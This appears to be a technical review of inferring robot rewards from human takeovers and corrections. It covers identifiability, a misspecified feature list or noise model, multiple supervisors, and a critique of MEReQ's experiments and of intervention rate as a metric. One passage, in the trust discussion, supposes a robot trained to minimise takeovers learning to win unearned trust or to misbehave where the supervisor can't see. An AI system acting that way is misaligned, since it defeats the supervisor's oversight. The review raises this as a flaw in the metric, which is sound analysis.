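Suppose the tip of an arm can be low or high, and at each step the arm chooses its next position. The learner has two features. One is 1 when the arm chooses the high position, with weight $w_1$, and the other is 1 when the tip is already high, with weight $w_2$. Here are the rewards under three pairs of weights:

| Position and choice | A: $w_1=-2$, $w_2=0$ | B: $w_1=0$, $w_2=-2.22$ | C: $w_1=7$, $w_2=-10$ |
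|---|---|---|---|
| Low, stay low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, go high | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| High, go low | 0 | −2.22 | −10 |
| High, stay high | −2 | −2.22 | −3 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards A, B and C all produce the same maximum-entropy policy. Reward A subtracts 2 when the arm chooses the high position. Reward B subtracts 2.22 one step later, which is 2 after discounting. Reward C adds 7 immediately and subtracts 10 one step later, which is 9 after discounting. Under each reward, choosing high lowers the discounted return by 2, so the arm chooses low 88% of the time. The same is true of every pair with $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 = -2$, so no amount of data from this arm would distinguish them.

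Rewards B and C differ from A by *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is 0 for the low position. For the high position, it is 2.22 for B and 10 for C. These additions cancel over a run except at the starting state, like the value terms in a reward made from log-probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that one number per state remains free, because a reward with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ numbers and the policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of them.

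The differences matter when the robot's operating conditions change. If the lifting motor weakens so that an attempt to go high succeeds only half the time, choosing high is worth $w_1 + 0.45\,w_2$. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect.

| Chance of choosing low | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arm | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Weak motor | 88% | 73% | 8% |
| Original arm, discount factor 0.5 | 88% | 75% | 12% |

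Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the maximum-entropy model can't guarantee the right best policy if the dynamics or the discount factor change. The guarantee holds only if the change is in where runs start. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large the error can get when the learner assumes slightly wrong values. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. At 0.5, the rankings are roughly unrelated. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, the theory can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

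One of their examples is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The two rewards are indistinguishable on the slippery grid, but on a grid where the agent doesn't slip, the first favours moving right and the second penalises it.

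These are worst-case results, and a short list of features avoids much of the danger. In the two-position example, if the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.89 when the person's was 0.9, the arm's preference would reverse only with a $\Phi$ above 200 for the high position. A penalty on large weights would rule out such a value. If the learner had only the feature for being high, assuming 0.9 for a person who discounts at 0.95 would inflate the weight by about 6%. The danger comes from lists in which two features describe nearly the same thing at different moments. Designers can easily write such a list without noticing.

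In the original setting, the intervention rate falls as it should, so this fault goes unnoticed until the tool, load or surface changes and the supervisor suddenly has to take over more often. The designer can check for it beforehand, without the supervisor, by refitting the reward from several starting weights and running each result in a simulator with altered friction or motor strength. If the fitted rewards produce the same behavior on the original arm but different behavior on the altered one, the data aren't enough to tell which reward is right.

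To settle it, the person has to supervise under different conditions. If they still choose low 88% of the time with the weak motor, $w_2$ must be zero, and if that falls to 73%, $w_1$ must be zero. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, provided the person's reward is the same in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails, which is when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second still gives identical results.

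A small difference between environments is also a poor test in practice, because it makes $w_2$ very sensitive to estimation error. An error of 0.1 in the supervisor's estimated log-odds shifts $w_2$ by 0.22 when the motor succeeds half the time, but by 2.2 when it succeeds 95% of the time. The test therefore requires a second set of takeovers under clearly different conditions. The supervisor also needs time to practice, because the model assumes that they know how the altered arm will respond.

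A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. On the last step of a run there is no future to consider, so only $w_1$ matters. Under the three rewards, the person would then choose low 88%, 50% and 0.1% of the time. But this requires takeovers near the end of runs, when a supervisor may have little reason to step in.

### A feature the learner doesn't have

Suppose the supervisor keeps the tip low because a raised arm blocks their view of a gauge. If the learner has no feature for the view, it will account for the preference through the weight on height, since height is correlated with a blocked view. The robot behaves well until someone moves the gauge. It then keeps the tip low even though this no longer helps the supervisor, and it may block the gauge in its new place.

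Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect gaps in the feature list with the rationality coefficient $\beta$. They estimate $\beta$ together with the weights, and fix the length of the weight vector at 1 so that a larger $\beta$ can't offset smaller weights. The estimated $\beta$ is high if some set of weights explains what the person did. If the person's behavior looks almost random under every set of weights, the estimate is low and the feature list is probably incomplete.

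In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The learner had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, the learner inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the learner had no feature, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

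But the check failed for some demonstrations from a different starting position, where moving away from the body also meant moving away from the laptop. The learner inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Other participants took a path that avoided their bodies but ignored the laptop, and pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered that confidence. Varied scenes are therefore more useful than repeated corrections in one scene. A longer feature list makes this problem worse because there are more features that could wrongly explain a correction.

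For pushes on a moving arm, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the only known feature is height, and the person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways. Pushing 3 units straight down would have changed the height by the same amount, so the difference in the denominator is $25 - 9 = 16$. If they had pushed 3 down and only 0.5 sideways, the difference would be 0.25, and $\hat\beta$ would be 64 times as high. The larger sideways push suggests they were trying to change something other than height.

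The learner then scales its weight update by the probability that its features explain the push. In a study with another twelve people, the researchers compared this with a learner that trusted every push. The new method ended with behaviour significantly closer to what participants had been told to teach when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two did equally well when the robot had it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better. Both reports fit the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't identify what the person wanted instead.

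The same check should work for takeovers if the learner estimates $\beta$ for each expert segment. If low estimates cluster at one point in the task, or the expert keeps taking over there after the weights have settled, that suggests a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could then stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections could ignore those that fit its model poorly.

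Learning the new feature requires more work from the person. In FERL, the method that Ngui and colleagues extended with scene edits, the person provides a few traces. For the gauge, they would start with the arm in front of it and move the arm aside. The training loss makes the feature fall along each trace, and it also pushes the starting values of all the traces toward one another and does the same for the ending values. The person has to know what they object to and deliberately put the robot in the bad situation. Using a virtual robot makes this safer, which is one reason Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality.

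Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person's demonstrations give little evidence about how much it matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this case. If a person moves the robot past a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The method compares how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies for simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the doubtful feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it refits the reward, it treats the new demonstrations as reliable about the named feature and unreliable about the rest.

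Twelve people tried three versions on a real arm, giving three demonstrations per task. The learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. These changes are on a scale set by the range of rewards among the test paths. Workload didn't differ significantly, and participants had no clear favourite.

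These gains are small, and much of the benefit came from the refitting. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When all three versions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the request but not the detection. Each demonstration took a person only about 17 seconds. The variation would be harder to interpret with takeovers, because expert segments start in different places regardless of what the person cares about.

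### A wrong model of human error

The three-push example assumed $\beta = 1$. The choice probabilities depend only on $\beta$ times the height weight, so assuming a different noise level for the person gives a different weight from the same ten pushes. The last column shows the average height if the robot follows the maximum-entropy policy for that weight at a temperature of 1.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Height weight | Robot's average height |
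|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (noisier person) | −6.90 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −3.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 (steadier person) | −1.72 | 0.24 |

A low push is best in every row. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if the maximum-entropy model is wrong only about the noise level, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. But their guarantee is for a whole reward, in which every weight scales together. A residual reward is added to a prior reward that keeps its own scale, so rescaling the residual can change which policy is best. Suppose the arm can either push at height 1, or take a detour that lowers the prior reward by 3 and then push at height 0. A robot that maximises the combined reward takes the detour if the height weight is −3.45, but pushes at height 1 if it is −1.72.

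A robot with this error goes much too far to satisfy a preference, or drops it whenever it is inconvenient. You can't detect the error from the ten pushes, because all three rows fit them equally well. To detect it, the supervisor has to steer toward a known objective for a while, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration.

Some errors are systematic, meaning they go in the same direction every time. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The feature for closeness to the table added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the best path by that measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts to keep the cup low, although all twelve together pointed to the right weight for the feature.

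In the bottle task, suppose a supervisor takes over at 8 cm and lowers the tip by half a centimetre per step, although the arm can move twice as fast. Over 12 steps the height feature adds up to 5.7, compared with 3.9 for the fastest descent to 2 cm. The learner would infer a weaker height penalty from the extra 1.8. The designer can check for this error by plotting observed minus expected height for each step after a takeover. A slow descent leaves an excess in the same steps each time, while random errors average out over many takeovers. Asking the supervisor to choose between a fast and a slow descent a few times would then show whether they prefer slow movement or just steer that way.

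**Reaction delay** can distort the inferred preferences. Someone who lowers the tip 0.5 cm per step and reacts three steps late will stop at 0.5 cm when they meant to stop at 2 cm. The fitted reward would then favor keeping the tip almost on the table. The designer can refit the reward with each action matched to the state one, two or three steps earlier, and check which shift best predicts held-out takeovers. This needs no extra human input, but a short reaction test with the controller would help, because experienced supervisors partly anticipate the arm's motion. People also take over late, because they react to progress that has already stalled.

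**Similar paths.** The maximum-entropy model gives too much probability to options that come in near-identical versions. In an example from *LESS is More* (2020), a person chooses between equally good paths on the left and right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the predicted chance of going left from 50% to 25%. If the person still goes left half the time, the learner must give the left path an extra reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to explain it.

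Counting nearly identical paths separately can also hide a real preference. Suppose the arm can make the low push in five nearly identical postures, but each of the other pushes in only one. The model then predicts many low pushes even without a preference for them, so the fitted height weight shrinks from −3.45 to −1.18. The designer can test for this by adding or removing near-copies of some paths and refitting, since the weights shouldn't change. The LESS model ("limiting errors due to similar selections") makes similar paths share probability instead of counting each in full. It needs nothing more from the supervisor, but the designer has to define similarity. Residual inference is less affected, because splitting a push into five copies also splits its prior probability five ways.

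### Several supervisors, or one whose standards change

Suppose Ana and Ben supervise the same arm. Ana's pushes have an average height of 0.1, which gives a weight of −3.45. Ben prefers high pushes and averages 0.9, which gives a weight of +3.45. If each contributes ten pushes and the learner pools them, the average is 0.5 and the fitted weight is zero. The robot then uses all three heights equally often, which neither of them wants.

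If Ana contributes three times as many pushes as Ben, the pooled average is 0.3 and the weight is −1.28. A robot that samples from the fitted policy pushes low 55% of the time, in the middle 29% and high 15%, and both supervisors keep intervening. A robot that maximises the reward always pushes low, so Ben's preference has no effect. Ana may have contributed more only because she is quicker to take over or slower to hand back control. The likelihood is computed over steps, so whoever holds the controls longest has the most influence.

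When supervisors have different preferences, the intervention rate levels off above the target and the weights swing toward whoever supervised last. The designer can test for this by fitting separate weights for each person. With ten pushes each, separate weights raise the log-likelihood from −22.0 to −10.7, far more than one extra weight would normally do by chance. If there are several features, the designer should also check whether the two sets of weights are proportional. Proportional weights suggest that the supervisors want the same thing but differ in how steadily they steer.

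The fix is to record who is supervising and keep a separate set of weights for each person. With residual inference, everyone can share the prior policy and have their own small correction. Each new supervisor has to provide some takeovers, although a penalty that pulls their weights toward the group's average would reduce how many are needed. If Ana and Ben share the robot at the same time, someone has to decide whose preference applies, because the takeover data don't determine that.

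The results in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assume that the experts share one reward, so it would also be a mistake to treat two people like Ana and Ben as the two environments that separate rewards A, B and C. The learner would attribute their difference in taste to a difference in dynamics.

One person can produce the same conflict over time. Suppose a supervisor becomes stricter as the robot improves, so their pushes average 0.3 in each of the first three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth. With ten pushes per round, pooling gives an average of 0.25 and a weight of −1.67, about half the weight that matches their current preference. Counting each round half as much as the next moves the weight to −2.19, but makes the estimate noisier, because the 40 pushes then carry about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

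Before discarding old data, the designer should find out what has changed. A supervisor who takes over sooner but then steers as before has a lower threshold for intervening, but their reward may be the same. To check, the designer can spend a few minutes in every session showing them the same few recorded runs and asking where they would step in and what they would do. Because the recordings stay the same, any consistent change in the answers comes from the person, not the robot.

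## Measuring whether the robot now does what the person wants

A supervisor may take over less often because the robot has learned what they want, or because they have become more tolerant. Researchers have four main ways to check: measure how much human control it takes to reach a target intervention rate, compare the robot's behaviour with a known expert's, score it with a known reward function, or ask the supervisor to rate it.

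### What each measure shows and misses

Chen and colleagues mainly count the expert samples a method needs before the intervention rate falls below a target. This count directly measures how much the person has to steer, and it doesn't require knowing the person's reward. But it leaves out the time the person spends watching, and it stops the first time the rate falls below the target. Suppose a robot's true intervention rate is 8%, each takeover lasts ten steps, and a round consists of ten runs of 100 steps. The average round then has eight takeovers. If takeovers occur independently, about 10% of rounds will have four or fewer and fall below a 5% target by luck. The chance that at least one of five rounds does so is about 41%.

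The second measure compares how often the robot and a known expert produce each value of a feature. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)} .$$

In this form, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the three-push example, the person chose heights 0, 0.5 and 1 with frequencies of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A robot that samples from the fitted distribution has a divergence of 0.02 from the person's choices. A robot that pushes at height 0 nine times in ten and at height 1 otherwise has the same average height as the person, but its divergence is 0.15. The divergence therefore detects differences that feature averages don't show. But it compares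 one feature at a time, so an arm that is low while approaching the bottle and high while pushing could match an expert who does the reverse. It also counts differences the person doesn't care about.

Scoring the robot with the expert's reward solves that last problem, because the reward's weights set how much each difference counts. A single total can still hide a bad trade, such as pushing faster but at a dangerous height. Both measures also require researchers to already know the expert's reward or policy, so the expert is usually simulated.

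Only the person's own rating can cover aspects of the robot's behavior that nobody listed as a feature. Korkmaz and Bıyık asked participants in their block-fitting study to rate the robot before and after learning, and most considered its effectiveness and speed of adaptation adequate. Chen and colleagues don't report any ratings. Ratings can also reflect politeness, novelty or the order in which someone saw the policies.

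### MEReQ with simulated supervisors

Chen and colleagues ran four simulated tasks. In each, a trained policy played the human expert and took over according to a fixed rule. In the highway task, the prior policy changed lanes freely, but the expert preferred the right-hand lane. The bottle task is the one described at the start. In the erasing task, an arm wiped marker off a whiteboard but pressed more lightly than the expert wanted. In the pillow task, the arm grasped the pillow anywhere, but the expert wanted it to grasp the centre.

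The erasing task has the simplest intervention rule. The expert takes over when the eraser has pressed with less than 2 newtons for five steps in a row, controls the robot for five steps, and then automatically hands back control. A robot that always presses with less than 2 newtons therefore has an intervention rate of 50%. A robot that presses at a steady 2.1 newtons has a rate of zero, although the expert's reward increases with force up to 4 newtons. With the weight of 2.0 that Chen and colleagues put on force, this robot gets 0.95 less reward per step than it would at 4 newtons.

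Each method had eight runs with different random seeds, and each run had ten rounds of supervision. MaxEnt-FT infers the full reward starting from the prior policy, and MaxEnt is the same method started from a random policy. HG-DAgger and IWR-FT learn by copying the expert's actions. Both copied the prior policy before supervision began so that they started from a similar level. The table gives the mean number of expert samples needed to reach each target, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval.

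| Task and target | MEReQ | MEReQ without pseudo-expert snippets | MaxEnt | MaxEnt-FT | HG-DAgger | IWR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 1,819 ± 456 | 1,990 ± 687 | 4,363 ± 1,266 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 1,871 ± 183 | 2,284 ± 1,039 |
| Highway, 10% | 1,208 ± 254 | 1,043 ± 154 | 2,871 ± 1,357 | 1,612 ± 673 | 1,754 ± 160 | 1,856 ± 1,214 |
| Highway, 15% | 965 ± 100 | 965 ± 37 | 2,005 ± 840 | 1,336 ± 468 | 1,458 ± 194 | 1,527 ± 930 |
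| Bottle, 5% | 1,707 ± 261 | 3,338 ± 1,059 | 5,298 ± 2,000 | 2,976 ± 933 | 2,519 ± 1,459 | 3,554 ± 1,118 |
| Bottle, 10% | 1,613 ± 141 | 2,621 ± 739 | 4,536 ± 1,330 | 2,636 ± 468 | 1,706 ± 785 | 2,280 ± 1,273 |
| Bottle, 15% | 1,604 ± 134 | 2,159 ± 717 | 4,419 ± 1,306 | 2,618 ± 436 | 1,692 ± 787 | 1,290 ± 516 |
| Erasing, 5% | 925 ± 51 | 989 ± 228 | 8,627 ± 3,019 | 1,899 ± 2,796 | 1,268 ± 827 | 4,236 ± 1,670 |
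| Erasing, 10% | 923 ± 45 | 989 ± 228 | 7,965 ± 3,610 | 1,899 ± 2,796 | 1,258 ± 842 | 3,643 ± 2,231 |
| Erasing, 15% | 923 ± 45 | 989 ± 228 | 7,965 ± 3,610 | 1,899 ± 2,796 | 1,258 ± 842 | 2,968 ± 1,934 |
| Pillow, 5% | 2,848 ± 699 | 3,086 ± 672 | 4,992 ± 2,375 | 3,188 ± 1,360 | 7,699 ± 624 | 9,645 ± 1,034 |
| Pillow, 10% | 2,398 ± 470 | 2,807 ± 558 | 4,127 ± 2,737 | 2,808 ± 1,135 | 6,490 ± 1,696 | 9,645 ± 1,034 |
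| Pillow, 15% | 2,284 ± 332 | 2,564 ± 633 | 3,993 ± 2,681 | 2,715 ± 913 | 5,427 ± 2,170 | 8,879 ± 1,960 |

Chen and colleagues write that MEReQ's advantage holds for every task and target. MEReQ needed fewer samples on average in 47 of the 48 comparisons with the four other methods. The exception is the bottle task at the 15% target, where IWR-FT needed an average of 1,290 samples and MEReQ needed 1,604. The intervals overlap there, so IWR-FT's lead isn't clear.

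Many of MEReQ's leads are also unclear. At the 5% target, its interval overlaps the other method's in seven of 16 comparisons. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but all seven differences also fail a rough test, which requires a difference larger than the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths. MEReQ is clearly ahead of MaxEnt-FT on the highway and bottle tasks, but clearly ahead of HG-DAgger only on the pillow task. On the highway task, MEReQ and HG-DAgger are nearly level, at 1,819 and 1,871.

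The interval for MaxEnt-FT's erasing result, 1,899 ± 2,796 samples, extends below zero, which is impossible for a count and suggests that a few runs dominate the average. Seven runs of about 700 samples and one of about 10,000 would give roughly these figures. In that case, a typical MaxEnt-FT run would have needed fewer samples than MEReQ's average of 925, and MEReQ's advantage would be that it avoids the occasional run that needs far more. That would still matter to a supervisor, and MEReQ's results vary less than those of the other methods in most of the table.

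Some of the high figures may also be too low, because the table doesn't mark runs that failed to reach the target in ten rounds, and for those runs the count is only a minimum. For example, IWR-FT has the same pillow result, 9,645, at the 5% and 10% targets. The rate may have dropped past both targets in one round, or the runs may have ended before reaching either.

### How much the pseudo-expert snippets contributed

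MEReQ's default version also learns from periods when the robot was in control and the expert chose not to intervene. In the bottle task, including these periods roughly halved the number of expert samples needed to reach the 5% target, from 3,338 to 1,707. It made no clear difference in the other three tasks, and in the highway task the version without them needed fewer expert samples on average to reach the 10% target. Chen and colleagues also found that including these periods kept the intervention rate steadier once it was low.

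This complicates the comparison between residual and full inference. In the released code, Chen and colleagues' example commands for the pillow task turn the snippets on for MEReQ but not for MaxEnt-FT. If they did the same in the other tasks, the like-for-like comparison is between MaxEnt-FT and MEReQ without snippets.

| Expert samples at the 5% target | MEReQ without snippets | MaxEnt-FT |
|---|---|---|
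| Highway | 1,990 | 4,330 |
| Bottle | 3,338 | 2,976 |
| Erasing | 989 | 1,899 |
| Pillow | 3,086 | 3,188 |

Only the highway result clearly favours inferring the difference. In the bottle task, the residual method needed slightly more samples than full inference, so its large lead in the main results seems to depend on the snippets. The snippets might have helped MaxEnt-FT too.

### The same intervention rate with different behaviour

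For the bottle task, Chen and colleagues also took each method's policy once its intervention rate had fallen to 10% or less and ran it 100 times for 100 steps each. The next table gives each policy's divergence from the expert on each feature and its average total reward per run under the expert's reward function.

| Policy | Tip to bottle | Bottle to goal | Effort | Height | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
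| Expert | – | – | – | – | −115.9 |
| MEReQ | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.460 | 0.177 | −140.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.240 | 0.167 | 0.707 | 0.284 | −157.5 |
| MEReQ without snippets | 0.265 | 0.194 | 0.479 | 0.219 | −184.7 |
| MaxEnt-FT | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.505 | 0.210 | −214.1 |
| IWR-FT | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.654 | 0.308 | −228.1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.500 | 0.236 | −231.1 |

All six learned policies met the same target, but their rewards range from −140.5 to −231.1. The takeover rule is triggered only when the tip is high or the bottle stalls, so a policy can avoid triggering it and still push slowly or inefficiently. MEReQ's policy came closest to the expert, with a reward 24.6 lower over 100 steps. That gap is equivalent to holding the tip about 3 cm too high throughout, or leaving the bottle about 7 cm further from the goal.

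HG-DAgger shows why both measures are useful. Its movements differ most from the expert's in effort and quite a lot in height, but it earned the second-highest reward because it got the bottle to the goal and effort has a weight of only 0.2. Chen and colleagues don't report the unmodified prior policy's reward, so we can't tell how much of the original gap each method closed, or whether some of them made the arm perform worse.

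### Why simulated experts favour MEReQ

In all four tasks, Chen and colleagues built the expert's reward by adding one term to the prior policy's reward.

| Task | Terms shared with the prior policy | Term added for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Collisions, speed | +0.5 for the right-hand lane |
| Bottle | Tip to bottle, bottle to goal, effort | −0.8 for height |
| Erasing | Sideways movement, distance to board, effort | +2.0 for force |
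| Pillow | Movement toward pillow, lifting, effort | −0.8 for movement relative to the centre |

(As printed, the pillow reward penalises moving toward the centre, so either the sign or the feature's definition must be a misprint.)

These simulated experts satisfy MEReQ's assumptions almost perfectly. Their reward is a weighted sum of features on the designer's list, and it differs from the prior policy's reward in only one weight, which is all MEReQ has to learn. A real supervisor might object to the height, speed and motor noise at once, and the list may not include noise. The simulated experts also follow policies trained on their rewards, so they don't steer in the wrong direction, react late or change their preferences. HG-DAgger and IWR-FT benefit less from these conditions because they don't use the feature list.

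The takeover rules can also bias the comparison. Three of them depend directly on the disputed feature, which favours MEReQ because nearly every takeover is then about the one thing it has to learn. The highway rule instead compares the expert's action probabilities with the robot's choice, and triggers a takeover after two steps of large disagreement. This may have helped HG-DAgger, since a similar rule also favoured it in the comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

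Results from simulated feedback can carry over to people reasonably well. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), feedback from real people was between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated feedback on most of the simulated robots, and on one it was better. But those people compared short clips and didn't have to decide when to interrupt or steer a robot. Simulated and real supervisors are likely to differ most in that decision.

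### Results with a human supervisor

Chen and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with a person. The highway task stayed in simulation, where the person took over with a keyboard, and the other two used a real robot arm and a SpaceMouse. They ran three trials of each method, continuing each trial until the intervention rate reached 5%.

| Task | MEReQ | MaxEnt | MaxEnt-FT | HG-DAgger | IWR-FT |
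|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 654 ± 174 | 2,482 ± 390 | 1,270 ± 440 | 864 ± 194 | 927 ± 237 |
| Bottle | 423 ± 107 | 879 ± 56 | 564 ± 35 | 450 ± 105 | 524 ± 130 |
| Pillow | 149 ± 20 | 376 ± 123 | 234 ± 141 | 456 ± 126 | 497 ± 301 |

MEReQ needed the fewest samples on average in every row. It needed about half as many as MaxEnt-FT on the highway and a quarter fewer with the bottle. Both differences are larger than the uncertainty by the same rough test as before, although the bottle result is close. MEReQ needed 210 fewer samples than HG-DAgger on the highway and 27 fewer with the bottle, but the uncertainties are about 260 and 150. As in simulation, MEReQ clearly beat HG-DAgger only on the pillow.

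Even these intervals may be too narrow. With three trials, a 95% interval should extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. If Chen and colleagues used 1.96, the intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide, and the advantage over MaxEnt-FT would no longer be clear on any of the three tasks.

One operator supervised each task, so the trials show how much results vary for that person but not between people. The operator got plenty of practice over three trials with each of five methods, which would help whichever methods came later. Chen and colleagues also assigned the preferences, telling the highway operator, for example, to keep to the right-hand lane where possible. The screen displayed both the original and the added reward for the current state. The experiment therefore shows that a person can teach MEReQ a rule they have been given,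 with a running score to guide them. It is weaker evidence that the method can find a preference the researchers didn't already know.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance could bias the results. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in by placing a waypoint. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. A novice could therefore produce a higher intervention rate than an expert for the same policy.

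Results differed more between the tunnels than between the groups, though, and only five participants were experienced. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the group difference look more certain than it is. Some evidence suggests that the operator matters less for the final policy. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), several untrained people taught a robot manipulation tasks, and the robot performed well with little variation between teachers.

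### When people intervene less for other reasons

Tiredness and trust can both lower the intervention rate even when the robot hasn't changed. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) assumes that people monitor and interrupt a robot less as they trust it more. The model in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) also includes how absorbed the supervisor is in another task.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) shows that trust can greatly affect how often people intervene. In its experiment, a robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and people could step in to move an object themselves. The robot never failed. In one condition it started with the glass, and in the other it moved the bottles first to build trust. Moving the bottles first reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for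 the glass among 201 people who watched videos online, and by 100% and 71% among 20 people with a real robot. The robot was equally capable in both conditions, so anyone judging it by its intervention rate would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

In that experiment the extra trust was justified. If the robot had been likely to drop the glass, the same fall in interventions would have been dangerous. A robot trained to minimise takeovers could learn to win trust in this way, or to misbehave where the supervisor can't see it. MEReQ gives the robot less incentive to do either, because it trains on the inferred reward and uses the intervention rate only to decide when to stop. But a supervisor who has stopped paying attention would still teach the robot, through the pseudo-expert snippets, that its current behaviour is right.

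### Whether fewer interventions make people happier

Driving research has tested the link between interventions and satisfaction more directly. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 commuters who steered a car that controlled its own speed. Over 165 drives, they intervened about once every 1.7 minutes and recorded their reasons by voice. With each driver weighted equally, 54% of interventions expressed a personal preference, 12% corrected bad map or sensor data, and 28% dealt with traffic the system wasn't designed to handle. A learner that treated every intervention as a preference would therefore be wrong nearly half the time.

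Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The correlation was significant for interventions in situations the system was meant to handle (−0.53) but not for other interventions (−0.32). With 17 drivers, those two figures are too uncertain to show that the other interventions don't matter. The study also can't show that reducing interventions would raise satisfaction, since some drivers may be harder to please.

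*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the system adapt its speed to the driver without inferring a reward. When a driver presses a pedal, the algorithm extends the correction back along the road to allow for slow reactions, averages the driver's speed with the system's own, smooths the result and uses it on the next drive. It copies changes to the set speed directly.

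The test group of 43 people drove a 4.5 km rural route in a motion simulator. After two practice drives, they made three drives with the ordinary system and three with the adaptive one. They could intervene in the first two drives of each set but not the third, and then filled in questionnaires. The researchers called the systems A and B and didn't explain the difference.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
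|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds driven, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Share of time pressing a pedal to intervene | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Share of time with a driver's change to the set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All five differences were statistically significant, but part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. If a driver raised the set speed by 5 km/h, the ordinary system didn't save the change. The driver had to enter it again on the next drive, where it counted as an intervention for as long as it was active. The adaptive system saved the change, and saved changes didn't count. This spared drivers some effort, but the pedal figure, which fell by nearly half, is better evidence that the new speeds suited them.

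Some drivers also liked the adaptive system's speeds but were less satisfied with the system as a whole. Forty of the 43 preferred its speeds, but only 34 gave it the higher general rating, and six preferred the ordinary system overall. Several of those six said they liked the new speeds but didn't understand why the car was driving above or below the speed on its display. Others found it irritating to undo something the car had learned from an accidental intervention, and neither complaint would have shown up in an intervention rate.

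Everyone drove the ordinary system first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. Drivers may therefore have been happier in the second half only because they had got used to the simulator. Randomising the order would have taken longer, and the researchers limited each session to an hour to protect concentration and avoid motion sickness. The participants were also colleagues who regularly used driver assistance. Still, satisfaction with the speeds rose by more than one point on average, which is a large gain and the best evidence here that adapting to interventions can give people something they want.

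### An evaluation that would answer these objections

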